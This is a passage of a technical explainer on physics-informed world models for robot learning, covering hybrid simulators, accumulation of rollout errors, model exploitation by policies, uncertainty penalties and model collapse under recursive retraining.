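# Physics-informed world models: learned simulators that keep known dynamics inside

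## World models, simulators and self-generated data

A world model is a program that predicts what happens next in an environment, given the current situation and an action. The environment might be a robot arm and the objects on its bench, or a road with traffic. Engineers build world models mainly so that a policy, the program that chooses the actions, can practise on predictions when practising in the real environment is too slow or too expensive. A physics-informed world model includes some established mechanics, such as Newton's second law, and uses a neural network to learn from data only what the mechanics doesn't account for.

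In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory says the field has no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, then proposes a very broad definition that covers the state changes of the physical world as a whole. Roboticists use a narrower one. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) count anything that predicts the next observation or state under a candidate action, whether it uses equations, a neural network or a video generator, so a physics simulator is a world model too. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead treat the traditional simulator as an outside standard and ask how far learned models fall short of it. The definition that includes simulators suits this subject better, because the interesting systems are part simulator and part network.

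### A block on a table

Take a half-kilogram wooden block on a table. A robot finger shoves it and lets go, and the block slides until friction stops it.

The state is whatever fixes what happens next: here, the block's position $x$ and velocity $v$. (While the finger is touching the block, the contact force counts as well.) An observation is what the sensors deliver, and it can hold less than the state. A single photograph shows where the block is but not how fast it is going. The action is the force $F$ that the finger applies during one short time step, and it is zero after the finger lets go. The transition is the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. For a finger that only ever pushes forwards, textbook mechanics gives

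$$v_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; v_t + \left(\frac{F_t}{m} - \mu g\right)\Delta t\right), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_t + v_{t+1})\,\Delta t$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\mu$ the friction coefficient, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The maximum with zero is there because friction can stop a block but cannot send it backwards.

A rollout applies the transition repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Suppose the block leaves the finger at 1 m/s, $\mu$ is 0.25 and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The speed goes 1, 0.755, 0.51, 0.265, 0.02, 0 m/s, and the block comes to rest 20.5 cm away. Only the first state is measured, and each later one is predicted from the one before, so small errors can accumulate along the rollout.

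The policy is the controller, which reads the block's position and speed and sets the force. If the task is to stop the block on a mark 20 cm past the point of release, a good policy releases the block at just under 1 m/s.

Real blocks move less predictably than this one. Kloss, Schaal and Bohg (2017), in *Combining learned and analytical models for predicting action effects from sensory data*, compared 200 recorded repetitions of the same push, with the same angle, speed and contact point, and found that the results varied widely and fell into two separate groups. This is a reason to define the transition as Wang and colleagues do, as a map from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The single-valued rule above is the special case where that distribution has no spread.

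### Three ways to predict the next state

A physics engine computes motion from written equations of mechanics and contact. The two formulas above are a very small example. An engine does not learn, so it needs the right equations and the right parameter values in advance. For the sliding block, the parameter is $\mu$ (the mass drops out once the finger has let go). If $\mu$ is set to 0.20 when the table's true value is 0.25, the engine predicts a slide of 25.6 cm, which is 5 cm too far. According to *Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2025), an object's mass, centre of mass and surface friction are often hard to measure outside the laboratory, and small deviations can greatly reduce performance. The equations are also idealised. The standard model of slow pushing, which Kloss and colleagues used, assumes an even pressure under the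 object and a constant friction coefficient, but recorded pushes often violate both assumptions.

A network trained on data alone learns friction from examples, which are records of state, action and next state, so it doesn't need a friction coefficient. With enough examples, it can also learn effects missing from the equations, such as that of a worn patch on the table. Collecting the examples takes time. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), one person spent about six hours per task recording some 600 episodes of a robot playing with mugs, ropes or boxes. That is manageable, but the examples also have to cover the situations that will matter later. A block that leaves the finger at 2 m/s slides four times as far as one that leaves at 1 m/s, and if a network has been trained only on slides at 1 m/s, nothing in its training ensures that it will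 predict this correctly.

A hybrid model computes part of each step from known equations and part with a trained network. For the block, it could keep Newton's law and use a network to predict the friction force from the block's position and speed. *NeuralSim* (Heiden, Millard and colleagues, 2020) did nearly this with recordings of a robot pushing flat objects across real surfaces. Tuning the physics engine's parameters still left a significant error in where the objects ended up. Adding a small network to correct the friction force inside the engine brought the predicted paths much closer to the recorded ones. A hybrid needs equations that are at least partly right and enough data to fill in what they leave out.

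Kloss and colleagues compared a neural network, physical equations and a hybrid of the two on the same real pushes. In the hybrid, a network estimates from a depth image where and at what angle the pusher touches the object, and the equations use that to predict the motion. The team trained on up to 190,000 examples, all at a pushing speed of 20 mm/s. With 2,500 examples, the hybrid's error in predicted translation was 25.4% of the average movement, against 33.6% for the pure network. With all 190,000, the pure network had the lower error, 17.4% against 19.3% for the hybrid. It also beat the equations alone, which had an error of about 19% when given the true contact data.

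They then raised the pushing speed to as much as 150 mm/s without retraining. The network's rotation error climbed to more than 88% of the error from always predicting no movement, while the hybrid did only slightly worse than the bare equations. They attribute the gap to the equations multiplying by the push speed, whereas ordinary network layers add weighted inputs and so have to memorise the results of multiplication. Planar pushing suits a physics-based approach because a good analytical model already existed. But the pattern is plausible elsewhere, with built-in structure helping most when data are scarce or when test conditions fall outside the training range.

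### Why anyone trains on predictions

For a block on a table, the policy could practise on the real table, but real-world practice is harder for most robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes trial-and-error learning on physical robots as often slow, expensive, difficult to reset and potentially unsafe. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) made the same point in *PILCO* about cheap machines, which wear out before the usual methods have learned anything. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *WorldSample* that each real trial shows the outcome of only the one sequence of actions that the robot took.

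According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), training a controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, takes eight million steps of 0.05 seconds each, which would be about 111 hours of continuous movement on a physical robot. A preliminary run that taught the robot to recover its balance included 17,723 falls, which do no damage in simulation.

Predictions can also supplement a small amount of real experience. Xue and colleagues trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting and assembling parts, through real trial and error, and used a video world model to generate variations on each real attempt. With the added data, average success rose from 56% to 82% and average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes. A learned model can be useful even where a simulator already exists. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) fitted a network to the output of a physics engine because the network's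 rollouts ran more than ten times faster and its derivatives could be used to improve the policy.

A policy trained entirely inside a model whose friction coefficient is 0.20 will learn to release the block at 0.88 m/s, which in the model stops it exactly on the 20 cm mark. On the real table the block stops at 16 cm, so the policy scores perfectly in training but misses every time in reality. More training in the same model will not help. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that optimisation can make this worse than an ordinary prediction error, because training favours whatever scores well, including actions that exploit the model's mistakes.

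Self-generated data are training examples produced by a learned model, whether they are used to train a policy or the model itself. Xue and colleagues use them only to train the policy. Their world model continues to learn from real attempts, which keeps its errors out of its own training data.

Training on a learned model's predictions goes back to 1990, when Sutton introduced Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna applied one learning rule alternately to real experience and to "hypothetical" experience from a world model learned at the same time. In a 6-by-9 maze, a learner that took 100 imagined steps for every real one had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. In 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen applied the approach to real hardware with PILCO, whose model attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Using PILCO,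 a cart learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of interaction. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained networks to compress images into a short vector and to predict the next vector, and the Dreamer systems built on that work. In 2020, Heiden and colleagues instead put networks inside a physics engine.

By 2025 and 2026 the work had spread in two directions. Video models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos predict camera images, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch, while controllers for humanoid robots tend to use compact physical states. SuperMimic, from October 2026, uses a plain neural network as its world model. A month later, *DynaMimic* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the equations of motion back into the world model. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) cut training to under a minute, with 4,096 parallel simulated environments supplying the data.

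### Where physics can enter

A world model can incorporate known physics through the equations it solves, its network architecture, its training loss, and a check on its outputs.

Every 20 milliseconds, Xing and colleagues' network predicts the force and turning moment at each of 15 parts of the robot's body that might be bearing weight, plus a residual force for effects such as unmodelled joint friction. The robot's equations of motion, with its known masses and geometry, then give the next pose and velocity, so the network never predicts the motion directly. For the block, the network would predict a friction force, and $F = ma$ would give the motion.

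The form of the network can rule out certain errors altogether, which makes the law a hard constraint. For example, a model can pass a network's output through a function that is always positive and apply the result as a force against the direction of motion. Friction can then never speed the block up, whatever the network's weights. Xing and colleagues shape their contact forces in a similar way, so that the floor can push on a foot but not pull it, and the sideways force never exceeds the friction limit. Other designs have the network output an energy function and derive the motion from that, which conserves energy almost exactly. Such a network would be a poor choice for the block, which loses all its kinetic energy to friction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the general point that a hard constraint encoding the wrong law biases the model in ways that a softer one would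 not.

The softer way to include a known law is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes violations, for example whenever the block gains kinetic energy with no finger touching it. Almost any model can be trained with such a term. But the law is then only a soft constraint, since the network will still violate it where doing so reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. The size of the penalty also needs careful tuning.

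A separate program can test a finished rollout against known mechanics and discard or repair it without changing the model, so a clip in which the block speeds up without being pushed never reaches the policy. This should work even for a model whose internals nobody can change, provided that someone can recover the positions and velocities, which is often hard. Wang and colleagues found that only six of 163 papers presenting a working model had an interface for querying the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model runs. A filter need not involve physics. Xue and colleagues choose among generated samples with learned estimates of reward and value, and a physically impossible sample could pass if it scores well on those estimates.

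A single system can use several of these approaches at once. DynaMimic, for example, uses both the solved equations and the constrained output layer. The Shanghai team acknowledges that the boundary between built-in structure and an embedded engine is not sharp in practice.

### What counts as reality

Many of these studies measure a model's accuracy against reference data that often come from another simulator. Liao and colleagues fit their world model to transitions from a version of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The contact forces that Xing and colleagues train on also come from a simulator. *∇Mimic* (2026) measures accuracy against MuJoCo run in high precision, which gives reference values good to about one part in ten million. Accuracy measured this way is agreement with MuJoCo, so a network could match to seven digits an engine that sets the friction coefficient $\mu$ to 0.20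 and still be five centimetres off on the real table.

Many papers report both real and simulated tests, so it helps to check which kind produced a given result. *NeuralSim* used real objects in its pushing experiment, but the "ground truth" for its swimming robot came from the MuJoCo simulator. PILCO was tested on a real cart and a simulated unicycle. Liao and colleagues count failures over 129,514 motions in simulation, and separately show the controller running on a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. Kloss and colleagues used only real object motions, but rendered the depth images by computer because the original recordings had none.

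Simulators are still useful for testing because they give the full state at every instant and any number of exact repeats, which no laboratory bench can do. But only real measurements can show how far a model drifts from reality, and a modest amount can help considerably. *Contact-UAN* (2026) added a learned correction to its engine's motor model and reduced a real humanoid's force-tracking error by 43% using six and a half minutes of recorded walking.

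## How prediction errors grow within a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so it carries over that prediction's error and adds its own. Whether the carried-over error then shrinks or grows depends on the system being modelled.

### A bound on the accumulated error

Let $x_t$ be the true state at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the predicted one, under the same sequence of actions. Write $f$ for the real transition and $\hat{f}$ for the world model's. The error $E_t$ is the distance between the two states. Inserting the term $f(\hat{x}_t)$ splits the next step's error into two parts:

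$$E_{t+1} = \|\hat{f}(\hat{x}_t) - f(x_t)\| \le \|\hat{f}(\hat{x}_t) - f(\hat{x}_t)\| + \|f(\hat{x}_t) - f(x_t)\| \le e + L\,E_t$$

The first part is the mistake the model makes in this one step. Suppose it never exceeds $e$. The second part is what the real dynamics do to an error that is already there, and suppose they multiply it by at most $L$. A rollout starts from a measured state, so $E_0 = 0$, $E_1 \le e$, $E_2 \le e + Le$, and after $T$ steps

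$$E_T \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = e\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1 the fraction is undefined, and the sum is simply $eT$.

$L$ depends on the physical system. Two blocks that slide at the same speed, one a centimetre ahead of the other, stay a centimetre apart, so $L$ is 1 for an error in position. If drag in a fluid removes a tenth of an object's speed at every step, $L$ is 0.9 for an error in speed. $L$ is above 1 for a weight on top of a light upright stick 43 cm long. Once the stick starts to topple, its tilt grows by about 10% every 20 milliseconds, so $L$ is about 1.1 for a model that predicts in 20-millisecond steps.

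With $e = 0.01$, the largest error that the formula allows is:

| $L$ | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

If the state is a position in metres and the per-step error $e$ is 1 cm, the 50-step prediction stays within 10 cm of the truth for $L = 0.9$, within 50 cm for $L = 1$, and within 11.6 m for $L = 1.1$. The last bound is too loose to be useful on a tabletop. With $L = 1.1$, a more accurate network also helps little, because halving $e$ halves the bound but about seven steps later it has grown back to its earlier size. Cutting the rollout from 50 steps to 10 at the same $L$ reduces the bound more than seventyfold.

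The formula gives the worst case, where every step's error is in the same direction. Independent random errors partly cancel, so at $L = 1$ fifty of them typically add up to about 0.07 rather than 0.5. A policy that reacts to the state can also lower $L$, as a hand does by moving under the toppling stick. This is probably why learned models of walking robots can run for 100 steps, even though the robots would fall over without a controller.

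The formula can also underestimate the error. It requires $e$ to cover every state that the rollout reaches, but developers usually measure the average error on recorded states. Once a prediction leaves the recorded range, the next error may exceed $e$. Contact can also drive nearby states further apart than any modest $L$ allows. For example, if two blocks slide towards the edge of a table a millimetre apart, one may stop at the edge while the other drops to the floor. A similar sensitivity may explain why the repeated pushes that Kloss and colleagues recorded fell into two separate groups.

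### What policy training does to the errors

So far, the actions did not depend on the model's predictions. During training, a policy chooses its own actions, and those that score best inside the model are kept. Suppose a thousand candidate actions are equally good in reality, and the model misjudges each by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The best-scoring action will look about 0.03 better than it is, because picking the top score means picking the largest overestimate. This selection turns errors that averaged out over the data into a bias. Training repeats the selection thousands of times, which can move the policy towards states where the errors are larger.

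Suppose again that the network has only seen the block slide at 1 m/s, and that the task is to stop the block on the 20 cm mark as quickly as possible. If the network happens to predict that a block released at 2 m/s also stops on the mark, training will settle on 2 m/s, and the real block will slide more than 80 cm. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can happen even when the network's error on recorded slides is tiny.

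Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, observed this error growth on two walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their world model, RWM-U, is a recurrent network with no physical equations inside. It predicts the body's velocity and the positions, speeds and torques of the joints 50 times a second. They trained it on a fixed set of recordings from walking controllers, then trained new policies entirely inside it without collecting more data, using 4,096 parallel rollouts of 100 steps in each round.

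The policy's reward, the score it earns at each step, included a penalty for uncertain predictions, and the team varied the penalty's weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robots had unintended collisions or could not walk. At 1.0, they walked stably, including on hardware. At 2.0 or above, they stood still or barely moved. High rewards inside the model therefore did not show that a policy would work outside it.

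The damage from exploitation depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that when a simulated arm only had to reach a target, good data coverage limited how much exploitation harmed policies trained without any penalty. In walking tasks, the same unpenalised methods led to collisions and falls.

### Shorter rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put accumulation and policy shift into one bound. They used two quantities, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One is the model's error $\epsilon_m$, the distance between its predicted distribution of next states and the true one, measured on the states of the policy that collected the data. The other, $\epsilon_\pi$, is how far the current policy has moved from that earlier policy. If rollouts run to full length, the real return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) can fall short of the predicted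 return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, is the factor by which each step's delay discounts a reward. Put in $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, a model error of 0.01 and an unchanged policy. The permitted shortfall is 198, when no policy can earn more than 100. As a guarantee this is worthless.

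Their alternative was the branched rollout. It starts from a state that the robot really visited, runs the model for $k$ steps under the current policy, and stops. Sutton's Dyna is the special case $k = 1$. Once the terms are collected, the bound on the shortfall becomes

$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states that the *current* policy visits. A longer rollout shrinks the first term, because more of the experience then comes from the current policy, and raises the second. Going from $k$ steps to $k+1$ tightens the bound only while $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. So even one model step pays only if the model's error is smaller than the policy's shift. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.04$, the best length is 23 steps.

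Janner and colleagues first replaced the unknown $\epsilon_{m'}$ with a pessimistic estimate, $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. This estimate is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length was zero, meaning the model would never be used. They then measured the error of trained models on a new policy's states and found that it rose more slowly when the model had more data. The case for short rollouts therefore rests on this measurement more than on the theorem. The resulting algorithm, MBPO, learned faster than earlier model-based methods, matched the final performance of the best model-free methods, and worked on long tasks on which other model-based methods failed.

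Short rollouts are now common practice. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the practical requirements for world models in robotics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 5 to 20 synthetic steps per real step in MBPO-style training once the model is good enough, and keeps the real steps to counter the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollout to the model's estimated uncertainty.

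A rollout of a few steps usually ends long before the task does, so the rest has to be estimated. For this, *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network that scores each predicted image for progress towards finishing the task. Its world model generates camera views of a two-armed robot, and the policy issues actions in blocks of 50, about 1.7 seconds of movement. *RISE* runs at most two blocks in a row from each recorded state, because errors accumulate in generated video.

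In 20 attempts per task on the real robot, the policies sorted bricks from a moving conveyor 85% of the time, packed a backpack 85% of the time and closed a box 95% of the time. RECAP, a method that learned from the same recordings without imagined rollouts, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60% of attempts. In a separate comparison on brick sorting, training without any imagined data gave 35%, and adding imagined actions that started only from recorded states gave 40%. Letting the rollout continue from an imagined state gave 70%, so the second block seems to have helped despite its extra error. The comparison has no result for a third block.

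Recorded data still had to make up a large share of the training mix. Success at brick sorting fell to 5% when the share was only a tenth, peaked at 50% at six tenths, and dropped to 30% at nine tenths. Yang and colleagues attribute the 5% result to the policy forgetting what it had learned from real recordings.

### Training the model on its own rollouts

Ordinary training gives the network a true state and compares its output with the true next state. The network therefore never receives inputs that contain its own errors during training, but in a rollout every input after the first does. Multi-step training feeds each prediction back in and penalises the error at every step. *Robotic World Model*, the same team's predecessor to RWM-U, starts from 32 recorded steps and trains on its predictions of the next eight.

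The derivation of the bound suggests why training on rollouts should help. Adding and subtracting $\hat{f}(x_t)$ instead of $f(\hat{x}_t)$ gives the same formula, but now $e$ is the model's error on true states and $L$ is how much the *model* amplifies an error in its input. One-step training reduces this $e$ but does not directly reduce $L$. Training on rollouts also penalizes a large $L$, though it may leave $e$ higher than one-step training would.

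An independent test fits that account. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model and compared one-step training with rollout training on ten 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, holding out each recording in turn. At 368 steps, a little over seven seconds, the error after one-step training was 5.9 times the error after rollout training, and rollout training gave the lower error on all ten recordings. For single-step predictions on short windows, one-step training gave slightly lower error, though on only six of the ten recordings.

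The better model was still far from accurate. On two held-out recordings, Singh compared both versions with a constant guess, the average state in the training data. After seven seconds, the normalised error was 3.8 for the one-step version, 0.94 for the constant guess and 0.54 for the rollout version, which is still more than half the error of the guess. The data covered one gait on flat ground and was a small fraction of what the original team used, so more data might well reduce the error. SuperMimic's plain network, for example, stays stable over long rollouts.

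### Penalties for doubtful predictions

RWM-U attaches a measure of doubt to each prediction. Five output layers sit on one shared recurrent network, and each predicts the next state. Where training data are plentiful the five tend to agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. Their spread $u$ reduces the reward:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

The predicted reward for an imagined action then has to outweigh the disagreement about its outcome. On the physical ANYmal D, with $\lambda = 1$, the best policy scored 0.91 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.79 for the controller that had recorded the data and 0.88 for a policy trained directly in a carefully tuned physics simulator. Four fifths of the best policy's data came from a simulator, and only 200,000 transitions, about an hour of data, came from the real robot. RWM-U therefore learned mostly from the output of a physics engine, although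 it has no physics equations built in.

Singh also used the model that Li and colleagues released to check whether the spread measures the error. The spread ranked errors well over 100-step rollouts. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, better than counting how many steps had passed. But it underestimated the size of the errors. If the spread were a proper standard deviation, about 68% of true values would fall within one spread of the prediction, but only 16% did at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps.

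A larger $\lambda$ could correct a spread that was too small by a constant factor, but the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. Relative to the first step of a rollout, the penalty on the hundredth is therefore nearly five times too small. Part of the cause is that the program averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all five, so their differences can't build up over the rollout. Letting each follow its own predictions raised the 100-step figure from 4.6% to 33%. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect of the faulty scale on a walking robot is unknown, though the 0.91 result shows that the penalty can work despite it.

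For video models, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to spot unreliable clips, which they call hallucinations. To make its training data they had the world model generate video for actions that a robot had really taken, then compared each clip with the recording for likeness, depth and motion, and scored its image quality. The network learned to predict the combined score from the generated clip, the actions and two earlier images, so during policy training it needs no recording of the real outcome. Its output $H$, between 0 and 1, then scales down the reward:

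$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a clip with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward.

On 50 clips labelled by people, the detector scored a randomly chosen bad clip higher than a randomly chosen good one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so a sharp picture is not evidence of correct motion.

The effect on the policy was smaller. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. But the same system without the detector reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from training in the world model. The detector raised success by 8 points on the Spatial tasks but lowered it by 2.4 points on the Goal tasks until the team raised $\alpha$ to 1. On a real G1 robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts, while WoVR, the baseline without reward scaling,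 got 29. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance.

### Errors that remain

Shorter rollouts limit how much error accumulates, and training the model on rollouts also helps to a degree. Neither corrects a mistake that is already present in the first step, such as a friction coefficient that is too low. Running the model for only two steps at a time from real states makes each rollout's error smaller, but the rollouts still err in the same direction, and the policy learns from all of them.

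Penalties reduce exploitation where the model's predictions show measurable uncertainty. Five output layers trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. If every recorded slide took place on a dry table and the table is now oily, all five will predict the dry slide, their spread will be small, and the penalty will be close to zero. The detector in HaWMPO has a similar weakness, because it learned to recognize bad clips from recorded actions and their outcomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-picked measures may miss some kinds of hallucination.

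Adding more real data did not reliably help. Li and colleagues kept the total at a million transitions and varied how many were real. The score on ANYmal D rose from 0.82 with no real transitions to 0.91 with 200,000, then fell to 0.78 with 400,000 and 0.59 with 600,000. They attribute the decline to a lack of failures in the real recordings, because their controller had walked the robot safely, while the simulator could easily supply falls for the model to learn from.

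A data-driven model needs examples of the situations an untrained policy gets into, and these are expensive to record on hardware. Known mechanics would help, since Newton's laws apply to a falling robot even if the training data contains no falls. Yang and colleagues, whose world model contains no physics equations, report that it can produce physically implausible motion in rare situations, and they name physical constraints as one way to fix this.

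## What happens when a model is retrained on its own output

An error in a rollout lasts only as long as the rollout, because the next one starts from a measured state. But if developers train a new version of the world model on the old version's rollouts, the new version learns the old one's mistakes as if they were facts about the world, and can pass them on when its own rollouts are used to train the next version. Over successive versions, the output can lose variety and move away from the real data, which researchers call model collapse.

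In this loop, the training targets come from the model. Multi-step training does not create the loop because its targets are still recorded states.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose a robot gives a block the same push 50 times, and the stopping distances follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. A world model for this one push needs only two numbers, a mean and a variance. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed distances most probable, which are the average of the 50 distances and their average squared deviation from it. To retrain the model on its own output, we draw 50 new distances from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, refit, and repeat.

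Each fit goes slightly wrong in two ways. The average of 50 draws misses the centre of the curve they came from, by a squared amount that averages 1/50 of the current variance. The fitted variance also comes out low, at 49/50 of the right value on average, because the draws lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. After $k$ fits with $n$ samples each, the fitted mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ satisfy

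$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu_k-\mu)^2] = \left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k\right]\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the true values. With $n = k = 50$, the expected variance is $0.98^{50} = 0.36$ of the original, and the expected squared shift of the mean is the remaining 0.64. So the variance that the model loses turns into error in its mean. The first fit, to real pushes, typically misses the true mean by 0.14 cm. The fiftieth typically misses it by 0.8 cm, and its predicted spread is narrower, so the model has become both more wrong and more confident.

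The averages understate the usual loss of variance because a few runs keep a large variance and pull them up. In the median run, the variance falls to about 13% of the original.

The real distances in the example do follow a Gaussian and the estimator is a standard one, so all of the damage comes from using a finite sample. Larger samples slow it down. With 5,000 draws per round, the expected variance after 50 rounds is still 99% of the original. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$. They also showed that correcting the low variance estimate does not prevent the collapse. Dividing by 49 instead of 50 keeps the *expected* variance at its original value, but with probability one the variance of any given run still goes to zero.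 The expected value stays constant only because a shrinking share of runs has an ever larger variance.

Rare events disappear in a similar way. If an event is missing from the samples generated in one round, the next model gives it probability zero and it never comes back. Suresh and colleagues found that an event's chance of survival depends on how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, if a robot's recordings contain five falls, the chance that any fall is left after 50 rounds is about one in six. An event recorded 500 times would almost certainly survive the same 50 rounds.

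### Collapse in language and image models

The best-known experiment is on text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model went off topic and described something translated into more than 100 languages.

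The team generated this text with beam search, which favours high-probability continuations and so probably caused some of the narrowing. In a second run they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, and performance fell only slightly.

Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) compared image generators retrained with generated images replacing the real ones entirely, with generated images added to a fixed real set, and with new real images mixed in each round. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they concluded that without enough fresh real data in every generation, the models must lose either precision (how realistic the images are) or recall (how much of the real variety they cover). Alemohammad and colleagues also modelled the common practice of sampling only the more typical images, which shrinks the variance further in each generation.

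### How much real data is enough

Many of the early experiments threw the old data away each round. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved that a single Gaussian trained only on its own output always collapses, as in the block example. They also proved that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is already close to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. This stability result is local, so it does not cover a model that starts out poor.

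In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models on a set of children's stories, either replacing the training set with generated stories or adding the generated stories to it. The error on held-out stories rose each round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. They saw roughly the same contrast in a model of molecular shapes and a model of faces, although the face model's error still rose slowly when they added data, and its images lost details such as glasses.

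They explain this with linear regression. If $T$ is the number of data points per round, $d$ the number of inputs and $s^2$ the noise variance, the expected test error after $n$ rounds is

$$\text{replace: } \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. Over all rounds, these terms sum to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Retraining therefore does limited harm, but every later model is worse than the first, which was trained only on real data.

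Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard the accumulating model fails badly, because after ten rounds its error is 1.55 times the first model's, while ten rounds' worth of real data would have cut it to about a tenth of the first model's. Some of the disagreement in this literature, including the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, comes from these different definitions.

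Sampling noise tends to cancel as data accumulate, but a systematic error does not. Suppose that each time a network is refitted it predicts slides 1 mm shorter than those in its training data, and that a share $r$ of each training set is real. The real part pulls the error back, so after $k$ rounds the predictions are

$$\frac{1-(1-r)^k}{r}\ \text{mm}$$

too short. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derived the same factor in a general bound for generative models that train on a mixture of the original real data and their own output. It is also the formula for error growth in a rollout, with $1-r$ in place of the amplification $L$ and rounds in place of steps.

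| Real share of the data | Error after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 mm | 50 mm | none |
| 1% | 9.6 mm | 39.5 mm | 100 mm |
| 10% | 6.5 mm | 9.95 mm | 10 mm |
| 50% | 2 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |

So a constant share of real data stops the drift from growing, but the error settles above the 1 mm of a network trained only on real slides. A 1% share hardly helps within any realistic number of rounds. Something similar may happen in diffusion models, which generate images or video by removing noise step by step. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolated one systematic error, caused by cutting the noise process short, and found that it alone causes progressive drift even when each round includes fresh real samples.

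For sampling noise the theory is more encouraging. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, refit a Gaussian to a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current fit, and the fitting procedure cannot tell which is which. Let $r_t$ be the real share of batch $t$, $b_t$ the size of the batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool once it has joined. They proved that the fit converges to the true distribution exactly when

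$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

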